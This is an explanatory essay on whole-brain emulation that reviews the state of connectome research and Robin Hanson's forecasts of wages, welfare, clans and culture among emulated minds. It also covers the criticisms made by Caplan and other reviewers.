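# The welfare and social life of emulated human minds

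## What an emulated mind is and how its life can be forecast

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Technicians would scan the person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its cells and their connections, and run the model. The running model, called an emulation, would think, talk and act as that person would. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who wrote a book forecasting how emulations would live, shortens the word to "em"; older texts say "upload". Nobody has emulated a human brain, so every statement about emulations' lives is a forecast, and the forecasts differ widely. Hanson expects emulations to work hard and be mostly glad to exist. Others fear that competition would remove whatever makes a life good, or that the first emulations would suffer, and some think minds on computers could be far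 happier than any human.

Hanson set out the economic argument in *If Uploads Come First*, a 1994 essay for the magazine Extropy. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, at Oxford University, wrote a roadmap of the scanning, modelling and computing that the technology would need. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) then described a whole society of emulations, including details such as its cooling pipes. The revised edition, published in 2018, is about a fifth longer.

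*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing emulation from simulation. An emulation produces the same outputs as the original through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, while a simulation need only match the outputs. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style well, but if someone asks about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory or would report that it had none.

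### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson's 1994 argument starts from doubt that anyone will understand intelligence soon. Designing a mind from scratch might prove one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt, and computers with the raw power of a brain might arrive well before anyone knew how to program them to think. Emulation avoids this problem in the same way as moving an old program to a new kind of machine ("porting" it). Programmers can do this without knowing how the program works, provided they know the language it uses. If a firm depends on a payroll program whose author died decades ago, engineers can reproduce what each instruction did on the old machine, and the new one will calculate wages correctly even though nobody understands the program's logic. In a brain, the equivalent of the language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses and single cells. The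 engineer must know how each kind of unit responds to the signals that reach it, and which units connect to which, but need not understand how they together produce a trait such as a sense of humour.

The comparison is weakened by the lack of a manual for neurons like the one for computer instructions. Hanson answers that ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and that brain states survive small disturbances, so a good-enough model of each unit should exist, "though it may be hard to find". He is arguing that emulation is possible, without giving a date or specifying how small the units have to be.

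Emulation therefore needs a scan, a model of each type of brain cell, and enough computing power. With present methods, a scan at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. Researchers fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre through the stack, and people correct its mistakes to produce a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images alone would fill between one and three zettabytes for a human brain. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes.

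The cell models have to supply what the wiring diagram leaves out. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists as missing the exact strength of each synapse, the current it passes, its delay, and the electrical properties of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain would take about 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory. Hanson's 1994 illustration assumed 10<sup>15</sup> instructions a second, about ten thousand times fewer. These figures are rough, and two versions of the 2025 report differ at least fiftyfold on the processing that a mouse brain would need. In both versions, memory and the links between chips are now tighter limits than raw calculation.

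### Copies, backups and speed

An emulation's state is data, so its operators could copy it from one machine to another. The two minds would be identical at first, with the same memories, but their experiences would then differ. All the copies descended from one scanned person make up a copy clan. A new copy would need no upbringing or training because it would already have the original's skills, which is why Hanson predicts that wages would fall. Some copies would exist for a single task and then end or retire. Hanson calls these "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work.

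Operators could also save a mind without running it. If a machine burned, the mind could resume on another from its latest backup, losing only what it had experienced since that save. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it). A saved mind that no machine is running is a paused mind, and it experiences no time passing, however long the pause lasts.

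An emulation's speed depends on its hardware. Hanson's "kilo-em" runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it lives through 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years, in one clock day. It could finish a forty-year career in just over two weeks. An emulation at one-thousandth of human speed would experience the same clock day as less than a minute and a half. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, over a range of at least a millionfold in either direction. A subjective year therefore costs about the same at any of these speeds, although a faster emulation incurs that cost in less clock time.

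The faster an emulated mind runs, the longer signal delays seem to it. Two kilo-ems, which run a thousand times faster than humans, could hold a natural conversation in virtual reality only if their hardware were within about 15 kilometres of each other. Light covers that distance and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second, roughly a human reaction time. A kilo-em could also live through ten years of misery in less than four clock days, so anyone adding up the happiness and suffering in such a world must count in subjective years.

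### The state of the technology in late 2026

Researchers are still working on small animals. The table draws mainly on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete maps | models with simulated bodies reproduce some behaviours |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | several whole-brain scans, with tracing still under way in 2025 | mostly single circuits |
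| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete for both sexes | whole-brain models predict some feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | detailed models of pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | human-scale runs with simplified neurons, as tests of hardware |

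The largest complete map appeared in journals in September 2026. It covers the 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The 2024 map of a female brain left out the nerve cord, which carries the commands that move the body. Larval zebrafish and *Danionella*, another small fish, are next to be mapped, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

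In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map of the female fly's brain into a running simulation, using about the simplest model the map allows. Each neuron adds up incoming current, leaks a little, fires at a threshold and resets. Every neuron has the same threshold and timing. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which the team found by trial and error. When the researchers switched on the cells that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. They then took some of the cells the model had picked out and activated them in living flies. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that some predictions held and others failed.

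The model predicts an impressive amount from wiring alone, and it is the best evidence so far for Hanson's porting argument. But feeding is close to a reflex. Fly brains also resemble one another closely, and Mineault points out that their wiring handles functions that depend on learning in the mammalian cortex. This matters for emulating people because much of what makes someone who they are is learned. The model also falls short of Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum requirements for an emulation, which include a variety of cell types.

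In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems joined a model of this kind to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. Its video shows the virtual insect walking, grooming, turning towards a smell and eating. But the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), presents the fly as a work in progress. One critic asked in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* how the brain model could steer a body without a modelled nerve cord, and whether it showed the activity by which a real fly keeps track of its heading. Mineault looked into a later wave of fly demonstrations and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of those whose code he could find had no complete loop from the senses through the brain to movement.

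Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The time and money needed to map a mouse brain make this hard to believe. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that newer methods could cut this to about five years and $100 million, which would still miss Eon's deadline. Schons expects a human emulation within the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also says a few decades, but this estimate is hardly independent, since one of the institute's scientists worked on Schons's survey. Shiu, who also co-wrote the survey, owns shares in Eon.

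Of Hanson's three requirements, the cell models seem most likely to come last, in which case he expects the change to emulations to take the world by surprise. Researchers need recordings of living brains to fit and test these models, and the most complete recordings so far capture about 80% of the brain at once in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues think mapping can scale up to mammalian brains, but that recording every cell in one may stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. They hope to learn from small animals how to infer a cell's behaviour from its structure. Most models also omit neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the activity of whole circuits and help to govern mood. Hanson warned in his Extropy essay that a model whose emotions were slightly wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

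### How Hanson forecasts

Hanson expects emulations to arrive sometime in the next century or so, and focuses on what would follow. He assumes that emulations exist and are cheap, and asks what standard physics, economics and psychology imply. Each answer becomes a premise for the next question. For example, fast minds must be close together to talk, so they crowd into a few dense cities. Dense hardware gets hot, so cooling pipes fill roughly half the cities' volume. Where a number is unknown, Hanson uses the most likely value or one that keeps the analysis simple. He usually assumes competitive markets and little regulation. In a chapter from the same period, *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he rightly called this use of basic social theory somewhat unusual in forecasting.

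The method depends on emulations having human minds. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign them beyond a few tweaks, and infers that findings about human workers and families also apply to emulations. This is reasonable, but those findings come from people who could not be copied, paused or sped up, so they may not hold for emulations. The forecast also depends on many steps of reasoning, and it may be improbable as a whole even if each step is more likely than not. Readers therefore do better to judge Hanson's conclusions one at a time.

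Two of Hanson's assumptions matter especially for welfare. The first is light regulation, which he assumes partly for convenience. He grants that strong worldwide limits on copying could prevent much of what he describes, though he doubts that governments could manage the surveillance required. His forecast therefore describes what would happen if copying were largely unregulated. The second assumption is that emulations would arrive while other artificial intelligence was less than halfway to human abilities, which would leave a long period of high demand for emulated workers. This assumption now looks weak, since AI has advanced much faster than emulation. If machines without human minds can do the work more cheaply, the economic pressures Hanson describes weaken, and so does the reason to make billions of copies.

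### Welfare and the zero point

Even if the forecast is right in every detail, whether the lives in it would be good is a further question. The answer depends on what makes a life go well for the one who lives it, which philosophers call welfare. Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), they have usually sorted theories of welfare into three families.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain count, where pleasure includes any experience that feels good. Preference theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not it is pleasant. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good even for people who neither want nor enjoy them.

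The theories often agree, but they could disagree about emulations. If a copy feels content, wants only to do its job, and has no friends or outside interests, a hedonist will say that its life is going well, and so will most preference theorists. An objective list theorist who counts friendship and knowledge as goods will say that its life lacks much of what matters. If a copy instead drives itself through painful work for a result it badly wants, the hedonist is the one who will object. All of this assumes that an emulation has welfare, which many would deny if it turned out not to be conscious.

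The zero point is the level of welfare above which a life is worth living and below which it is not. Hanson relied on something like it in 1994, when he imagined a lawyer deciding whether to allow a copy of herself. He wrote that she might agree if the copy would consider its life "worth living", meaning that it was better to have existed than not. For a hedonist, the zero point is where pleasure and pain balance over the whole life. Supporters of the other theories need a way to weigh frustrated wants against satisfied ones, or bad things against good, and they do not agree on one.

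The lawyer's consent doesn't prove that the copy's life would be above zero, because she decides beforehand and may be wrong about how that life will feel. A copy's wish to go on living doesn't prove it either, since a person can dread death even when their life contains more bad than good. Some philosophers add that existing cannot be better for anyone than never existing, because if someone never exists, there is nobody for that to be worse for. They can still use a zero point if it compares the good in a life with the bad in that same life.

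## Why cheap copying would push wages towards subsistence

For most of history, ordinary people earned about enough to stay alive. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains this with two inputs, land and labour. The supply of land was fixed, but the supply of labour could grow as people had children. Each extra worker on the same land added less to the harvest, so populations grew until an additional worker produced only enough to live on. Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who described the pattern in 1798. Industrialisation ended this pattern because machines replaced land as the main input used alongside labour. Workers became the scarce input, and pay rose as output grew roughly twentyfold.

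Emulation would end the scarcity of workers, since factories could make them as fast as they make machines. Hanson therefore expects wages to fall back towards subsistence. For an emulation, a subsistence wage would just cover the cost of its hardware, energy and cooling.

### The contract lawyer

In a 1994 essay in Extropy, Hanson describes an emulation who practises contract law. She does not mind whether more minds like hers exist, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. She would consider the copy's life worth living only if its wage covered some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, a lender can advance the price of the hardware, and the copy can repay the loan and still be glad to exist. She therefore sets a minimum income and agrees to more copies whenever the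 market wage is higher.

Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage falls. Lawyers who will accept only high wages stop making copies and later leave the trade, while those who will accept low wages carry on. Most emulations could find such copying repugnant without changing the outcome, because Hanson's argument requires only a few who are willing. He adds in a note that there must be enough of them to prevent a conspiracy to keep wages high.

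In this invented example, clients spend $120 million a year on contract work regardless of the price, so doubling the number of lawyers halves what each one earns. Running one emulation costs $10,000 a year. Three emulated lawyers are willing to copy themselves if a copy will earn enough. Ana's minimum is $60,000 a year, Ben's is $30,000 and Cora's is $15,000.

| Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Left after running costs | Who would still add copies |
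|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $120,000 | $110,000 | Ana, Ben and Cora |
| 2,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | Ben and Cora |
| 4,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | Cora |
| 8,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | nobody |

If every other lawyer wants more than $15,000, they have all left by the last row. There are then eight times as many contract lawyers as before, all of them Cora or her copies. If clients bought much more legal work as it got cheaper, it would take more copies to push the wage down to $15,000, but it would still end there because that is the least Cora will accept.

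Hanson concedes that this would take time, because new workers learn most of a job from the people around them and a market can absorb only so many at once. A large family of copies would also think alike, which is a handicap in creative trades but perhaps an advantage in contract law, where clients may value a standard product. A trade that no emulation has practised would be protected only briefly, because investors could pay to train one copy and then sell the labour of thousands, much as software firms recover the cost of writing a program.

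### How lenders and markets would select values

The wage in the example stops falling at $15,000 because of what Cora wants, although she could live on less. Hanson calls this a values limit. At a subsistence limit, by contrast, a copy paid any less could not cover its costs. He accepts that few productive people today would work for bare subsistence, so if values stayed as they are, wages would settle somewhere above it.

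But he expects values to change, because copying changes who makes up the population. Suppose a lender finds Dan, who is as good a lawyer as Cora and would accept $12,000. At the going wage of $15,000, each copy of Dan can pay lenders up to $3,000 a year beyond its running costs and still have the income it wants. Lenders will therefore back Dan until 10,000 of his copies earn $12,000 each and Cora's copies are out of work. Lenders would look for people like Dan in every trade. Investors who looked ahead would seek out capable people with what Hanson calls the most extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay. Selection would work much faster on copies than it does on families, because a copy starts with the original's values intact, while children often grow up to reject their parents' values.

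Hanson expects this process to favour minds that put their money wherever it earns most over the long run, whether in new copies, new skills or rest. An emulation that is reluctant to copy itself will leave few descendants, but one that copies itself wildly, for the pleasure of having more of itself around, will also lose out once its copies cannot earn enough to support themselves. The process does not favour poverty for its own sake, but the winners would give up anything that did not raise their productivity enough to cover its cost. This does not settle how such a life would feel or whether the selected minds would be docile.

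### How close to subsistence

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that by the time technicians have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs, and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In the invented example, that means no more than about $40,000. One scan might yield only someone like Ana, but a thousand scans, each with many variants, should include someone both able and cheap for nearly every job.

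The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's and the book's most persistent critic, quotes its two main assumptions on Econlib, that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves into new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing. In the same passage, Hanson predicts that extra pay for talent would mostly vanish. A brilliant mind would be as easy to copy as a mediocre one, so employers would pay both about the same, apart from the cost of training. Employers would also hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than firms do now.

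A factor of four is a wide range, and the reviewer Peter McCluskey asked whether Hanson meant wages 50% above subsistence or 1%. Hanson replied in *4 Age of Em Web Reviews* that he had not felt able to estimate this, but offered a guess. Workers at the 90th percentile of productivity now produce about twice as much as those at the 10th percentile in the United States, and five times as much in the developing world. He would expect a ratio of 1.1 or 1.2 among emulations. His reasoning seems to be that the least productive worker who can still find a job just breaks even, so how much the others have to spare depends on how much more they produce than that worker. Hanson thinks this might give a typical emulation two spare hours a day, mostly spent competing for status. The two-hour figure is a guess that depends on his guess about the ratio, but it gives a better idea of the life he has in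 mind than the factor of four does.

Another reviewer, Peter St Onge, estimated that wages would be ten billion times subsistence because an emulation would cost so little to keep. Hanson was right to dismiss this. A lower cost of living reduces the wage at which another copy is worth making, so wages fall too.

### Limits on copying

Hanson expects voters to demand limits on copying, but he sees difficulties besides surveillance. In his Extropy essay, he argues that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, some country would allow copying, so limits elsewhere would only delay the change. Even under a world government, people might copy in secret and hide the results with encryption. He also thinks delay would increase inequality. Hardware would keep getting cheaper, so the first few dozen people scanned could run fast and copy themselves widely from the start, and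 might fill almost every job before anyone else arrived. He would prefer governments to tax copies and compensate the losers, though he notes that if each copy counts as a person, this would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

Custom might limit copying where law could not. One reviewer suggested that copying oneself could become as taboo as teenage pregnancy, but Hanson answered that wages would still collapse if emulations broke the taboo as often as teenagers do. Clans might also restrict their own numbers to keep their wages up, as Hanson suggested in 1994, but each clan would gain by adding copies while the others held back.

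A more detailed scheme appears in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One participant proposed treating all the copies of a person as a single legal unit, with one set of votes, one basic income and a duty to support its own members. Copies that wanted independence would wait for a place in a yearly quota that would rise with the economy. Another participant replied that such rules need a single power able to enforce them everywhere. Also, if some units chose to have many poor members, those members would make up most of the population, so the typical emulation would be poor even if the typical unit was not.

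Hanson is too pessimistic about enforcement. A few secret copies would hardly affect wages. In the invented example, adding 100 illegal lawyers to the first 1,000 would lower pay from $120,000 to about $109,000. Wages would fall to subsistence only with copying on a vast scale, which would need huge amounts of hardware, electricity and cooling, and these are harder to hide than data. Inspectors could monitor the data centres without inspecting the minds themselves. Enforcement would be harder in a country that wants the copies and has its own data centres, so limiting copying there would require international agreement.

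### Biological humans as investors

Biological humans would compete with workers who cost less than a person's food and rent, and Hanson expects them to earn no wages at all. He also expects them to get rich quickly. At the start they would own all the land, companies and patents, and the emulations' economy would make these more valuable. In 1994 he argued that almost everyone could come out ahead if people held a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, and if a large part of emulations' wages went to repay those loans. Caplan agreed in Econlib (2011), and summed it up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". (Julian Simon was an economist who argued that growing populations make people richer.)

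This picture leaves out people who own nothing but their ability to work, as several of Caplan's readers pointed out. One added that rising land rents could ruin anyone who did not own a home. Hanson advises people to diversify early and, if possible, to sell a share of their future wages for other assets. That is sensible for someone with savings, but it offers little to the many people who have none. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a bleaker outcome in which most humans scrape by on meagre savings or state support. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are much more optimistic in *Life after work*, where they expect full automation to destroy wages but still make most people far better off, partly through investment income. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

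In his Econlib review, Caplan objects that Hanson makes this future sound worse for humans than it is. Hanson calls them "marginalized" in the book, but Caplan argues that people who own most of the world's wealth are not marginal, even if they don't work. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had borrowed the word from his audiences, who disliked the idea that humans would no longer be at the centre of events, even when they understood that humans would own most of the wealth. Caplan has the stronger argument as long as humans keep their property.

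He doubts that they would keep it. Emulations would live through millennia in one human year, and each generation would have its chance to seize what the humans own. Caplan supposes a risk of only 0.5% per generation and gets about 40% per human year, which implies roughly 100 generations a year. The chance that humans keep their property through all of them is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times:

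1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 1 − 0.61 = 0.39

Over two years the risk would be about 63%.

Hanson answered that he had called a comfortable retirement for humans "a reasonable hope", never a guarantee. He expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two of clock time, and says little about what would follow. Caplan replied by asking whether the sum was wrong and, if so, why.

The arithmetic is correct, but two of its inputs are doubtful. If emulations ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted 25 of their years, 40 generations would pass in a human year, and the risk would fall to 18%. The calculation also treats the risk in each generation as independent. If the uncertainty is about whether the legal system protects owners at all, then a system that has survived ten generations will probably survive the next ten, and the risk builds up much more slowly. Hanson gave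 a reason in 1994 to think the legal system might protect owners. Short people don't kill the tall, he argued, because the two groups live mixed together and depend on the same laws, and a group that robs another could be robbed next. Revolts come more often from people whom others keep apart, so he warned against banishing emulations or treating them as property. None of this gives an estimate of the risk, and neither does Caplan's argument, since his 0.5% is only an illustration. But Caplan is right that a small risk per generation shouldn't reassure humans, who would live through many generations of emulations.

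### Would the economy double every month?

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that an economy of emulations could double roughly every month, because the slow growth of the human workforce would no longer limit it. At that rate, it would be about 4,000 times larger after a year.

Caplan's review quotes the book's two arguments for this. The first starts from a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, the printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times longer, in five weeks. The second is that growth has sped up sharply before, when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming, by more than fiftyfold each time according to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and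 a month.

Caplan calls monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". Zoning rules alone could slow growth, as could shortages of natural resources, a lack of good sites, or any essential task that emulations did badly and humans had to do at their own pace. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan allows a few extra percentage points of growth a year. If that means three, the economy would double about every nine years. Hanson replies that a sceptic could also have cited bottlenecks before farming or industry, and that any city that removed its bottlenecks could soon dominate the world. Caplan answers that monthly doubling would mean clearing a new and bigger set of obstacles every few weeks.

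The evidence for monthly doubling is weak. Two past jumps don't establish much of a trend, and a printer that makes half of its own parts is far less capable than a factory that makes advanced chips. But Caplan's one-in-a-million odds are no better supported, and his objection barely affects the wage argument, which only requires copies to multiply faster than the demand for their work. If a shortage of chips slowed growth, the rent on existing chips would rise, and emulations would pay their wages to the owners of the hardware. Slow growth would matter much more to humans living on investments.

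### If AI does the work first

Hanson based his slow timetable for AI partly on estimates from veteran researchers. He told Gizmodo that they typically thought their subfields had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At that rate, the full distance would take two to four centuries. But according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, and the memory chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 to 171 million agents based on leading models.

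Hanson's wage argument applies to any worker that factories can duplicate, whichever technology comes first. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) contains the same logic in a model of AI and wages. For work that AI can do, employers pay the wage or the price of the AI, whichever is lower, so the wage equals that price while they are switching over. By the same logic, cheaper AI could make emulations unprofitable. If software could do a year of contract work for $2,000, the wage would fall to $2,000, and no emulated lawyer could cover running costs of $10,000, so lenders would not finance even one copy of Cora.

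Emulations would probably cost more to run than other software that could do the same work. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) cites estimates that a brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an emulation, which has to model the biology too, would need 10<sup>19</sup>, or 10 to 1,000 times as many. These figures are rough, and software that matches a worker might need more computing than a brain or much less. Still, an engineer who only wants software to do a contract lawyer's work has no reason to simulate the parts of the brain that store childhood memories.

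Recent economic papers give less pessimistic forecasts for wages than Hanson's, mostly because they study less perfect substitutes for workers. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) finds that a falling share of income going to labour accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, and estimates that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrial countries examined. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows when AI might instead lower wages. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers switch between workers and AI when relative prices change. Above 1, more AI shrinks labour's share of income, but wages fall only above about 3. The elasticity for a perfect copy of a worker is infinite, so the reassuring results do not apply to such copies. In *Scenarios for the Transition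 to AGI* (2024), automation displaces workers while growing capital makes them more productive. Wages can rise forever if machines remain unable to do enough tasks, but they collapse as automation nears completion. None of this need happen soon. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, pay in cognitive jobs in 2030 is far above subsistence, at 11.5% below what it would have been without AI.

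Restrepo's model includes the case where machines can do every job. A person's wage can then be no higher than the cost of the computing needed to replace them, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Yet workers as a group earn more than they did before. To show this, Restrepo imagines some of them moving to a zone without AI and producing as they used to. If the economy is efficient, this move cannot raise total output, so they must already earn at least as much outside the zone. He acknowledges that the proof fails if people and machines compete for something scarce, such as land. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects the effects of this scarcity to eventually outweigh these gains. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

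Emulations would lose out even in Restrepo's version, where workers earn the price of the computing that could replace them. A biological human can spend that wage on food and a home, but an emulation needs at least that much to pay for its own hardware. If software that is cheaper to run than the emulation sets the wage, the emulation's wage won't cover its hardware costs.

If AI keeps its lead, nobody would have a reason to make billions of emulations for their labour. Emulations would exist because somebody wanted them for their own sake, perhaps people hoping to outlive their bodies or families unwilling to lose someone. They would live on savings, gifts or public support, as biological humans would. Copying could still make most of them poor, because an emulation that copies itself must divide its money among the copies. If a few kept copying themselves until each copy could barely pay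 for its hardware, those copies could soon outnumber everyone else.

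## The view that most emulated lives would be worth living

Hanson expects most emulations to be poor and work long hours, but he thinks they would be glad to exist. He thinks this partly because even a poor emulation could live comfortably, and partly because of the kind of person he expects employers to copy.

### Work, leisure and retirement

Hanson estimates that an emulation would work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. Low wages would make long hours necessary, and employers would mostly copy people who already liked working that much. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), a conference talk, he guessed that 80% of the work would be office work at a virtual desk. The rest would need a physical body, anything from a supertanker to a tiny machine in a factory. The worker could leave that body for a coffee break.

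Comfort would take few resources, because a sea view in virtual reality is only a little more data. Emulations need never see dirt or feel hunger, sickness or intense pain. In Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson says he expects their virtual rooms to look like ordinary offices, bars and parks, since people know how to behave in such places. One participant in *Superintelligence 18* objected that emulations who cared about luxury would lose out to others who thought only of their jobs. Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not distract anyone but thought they could still be luxurious. Emulations would also tend to run faster during their time off. If a team ran about 700 times faster than it did at work, it could take a subjective day off while its customers waited two minutes.

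Employers could copy a worker at any point in a career, so they would mostly choose people near their peak. Hanson puts that peak at around age 40 to 50 today and expects it to be 50 or more for emulations, though it would vary by job. He cites a finding that painters who work by trial and error do their best work at 46 to 52, and those who start from a clear concept at 24 to 34. Older people are on average calmer, more trusting and less prone to crime, so a society of older emulations should be peaceful. An emulation could also learn how its own career and marriage would probably go by watching older copies of itself in the same job.

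After a century or more of adapting to particular tools and customers, a mind would become too inflexible to compete with younger ones and would have to retire. Hanson thinks it could afford to retire by running more slowly, which costs less per clock year. A subjective year would cost as much as before, so slowing down helps only because savings earn interest in clock time. A slower retiree would also live through more history in each subjective year. If a worker ran at a thousand times human speed and retired to human speed, the whole age of emulations would give it only a year or two of peace before the next upheaval. He adds that a retirement home might break its promises without its slow residents noticing.

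Emulations would also have less leisure than they remembered. Hanson describes a plumber who recalls working only two hours a day. Each morning the plumber splits into a thousand copies, each copy does a two-hour job, and all but one of them then end. The remaining copy has the rest of the day off and remembers a life of leisure, but work fills more than 99% of the copies' combined waking hours. Since short-lived copies would do most of the work, most hours of emulated life would be spent working, and pleasant evenings would add little to total welfare. Hanson's case therefore depends heavily on whether emulations would like their work. He thinks they would, because the most productive people today tend to be workaholics who are absorbed in what they do.

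### Clans and teams

Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about a thousand people. The copies of each person would form a clan and all use the same single name, such as "John". He told one audience that some of its members may have felt as children that they came from another planet and would one day meet others from it. For emulations this would be more or less true, because each could talk to millions of others who shared its memories and habits of thought.

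He predicts that copies would trust one another more than even identical twins do, since each can largely guess what the others want and how they will act. A clan could therefore borrow money as a unit, bargain over wages, and accept liability for its members' crimes, which would give it a reason to police them. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, goes further, arguing that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

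Copies of the same person can still come into conflict, as when two copies of an ambitious lawyer want the same promotion. Hanson expects clans to stop their members from arguing or competing, and thinks members would get on better if they seldom met in person. Most of an emulation's companions would then have to come from outside its clan.

Copying complicates ordinary friendship. Suppose Eva and Finn are friends, and their employer makes five copies of Eva and three of Finn. Nobody knows which Eva should invite which Finn to a party. If Finn tells one Eva a secret and that copy ends, the other Evas won't know the secret. Hanson's solution is to copy a whole team of a hundred or a thousand people together, with their friendships and love affairs intact. When the job is over, the team ends or retires together. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?*, he predicts that emulations would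 identify more with their teams than with their individual personalities and abilities.

Teams of this kind would suit jobs that need many identical workers, while colleagues in specialised trades would come and go separately. This seems the best supported of Hanson's social predictions, because such teams would solve a problem that any society of copies would have. They would also give emulations a group of friends who never move away, which many people now lack. But team members would mostly socialise with each other, and teams would hardly ever break up, which would be hard on anyone who disliked their colleagues. Even outside the team, Hanson expects an emulation to meet versions of the same few hundred people repeatedly.

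### Love, religion and values

Emulations would reproduce by copying, so they would not need sex. Hanson thinks some would accept changes to their minds that reduced their desire for it, but he expects most to keep wanting sex and lasting partners, since these desires are deeply rooted and married people tend to be more productive. Clans would know from experience which other clans their members got on with. In his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a copy of Elon Musk looking up how often copies of Taylor Swift agree to go out with copies of Elon Musk. Some emulations might also let anyone copy and run them as lovers. Hanson argues that these "open source" lovers would set a minimum standard for other relationships.

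Hanson bases his forecast about religion on a theory of history. Foragers, he argues, could mostly do what felt natural. Farmers had to get used to property, marriage, inequality and war, which they did through religion and strong pressure to conform. As people have grown rich over the last few centuries, that pressure has weakened and their attitudes have drifted back towards those of foragers, with more leisure, more art and less deference. Emulations would be poor, as farmers were, and would have to behave in ways that feel even less natural. Hanson therefore expects them to value work, honour, order and hierarchy more than rich people do now, and leisure, travel and variety less, though their attitudes to sex would stay closer to those of foragers. He also predicts more ritual, perhaps including group singing. Existing religions could continue, but they would need to decide questions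 such as whether an emulation is guilty of a sin its copy commits.

Caplan objects in Econlib (2016) that income and conservatism hardly correlate. Richer people and societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. This weakens the broad version of Hanson's theory more than the prediction about religion, which also rests on a correlation between religion and productivity among workers today. But averages are a poor guide when the whole population is copied from so few people. If a few hundred clans fill most jobs, billions of emulations could be secular because they are copies of a handful of very able atheists.

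### The people employers would copy

Hanson predicts the personality of emulations from the traits of people who do well at work today. He expects them to be intelligent, hard-working, conscientious, agreeable, outgoing and not neurotic, and to tend to rise early. He compares them to Olympic gold medallists and heads of state, because employers could choose the best few hundred people from the billions alive.

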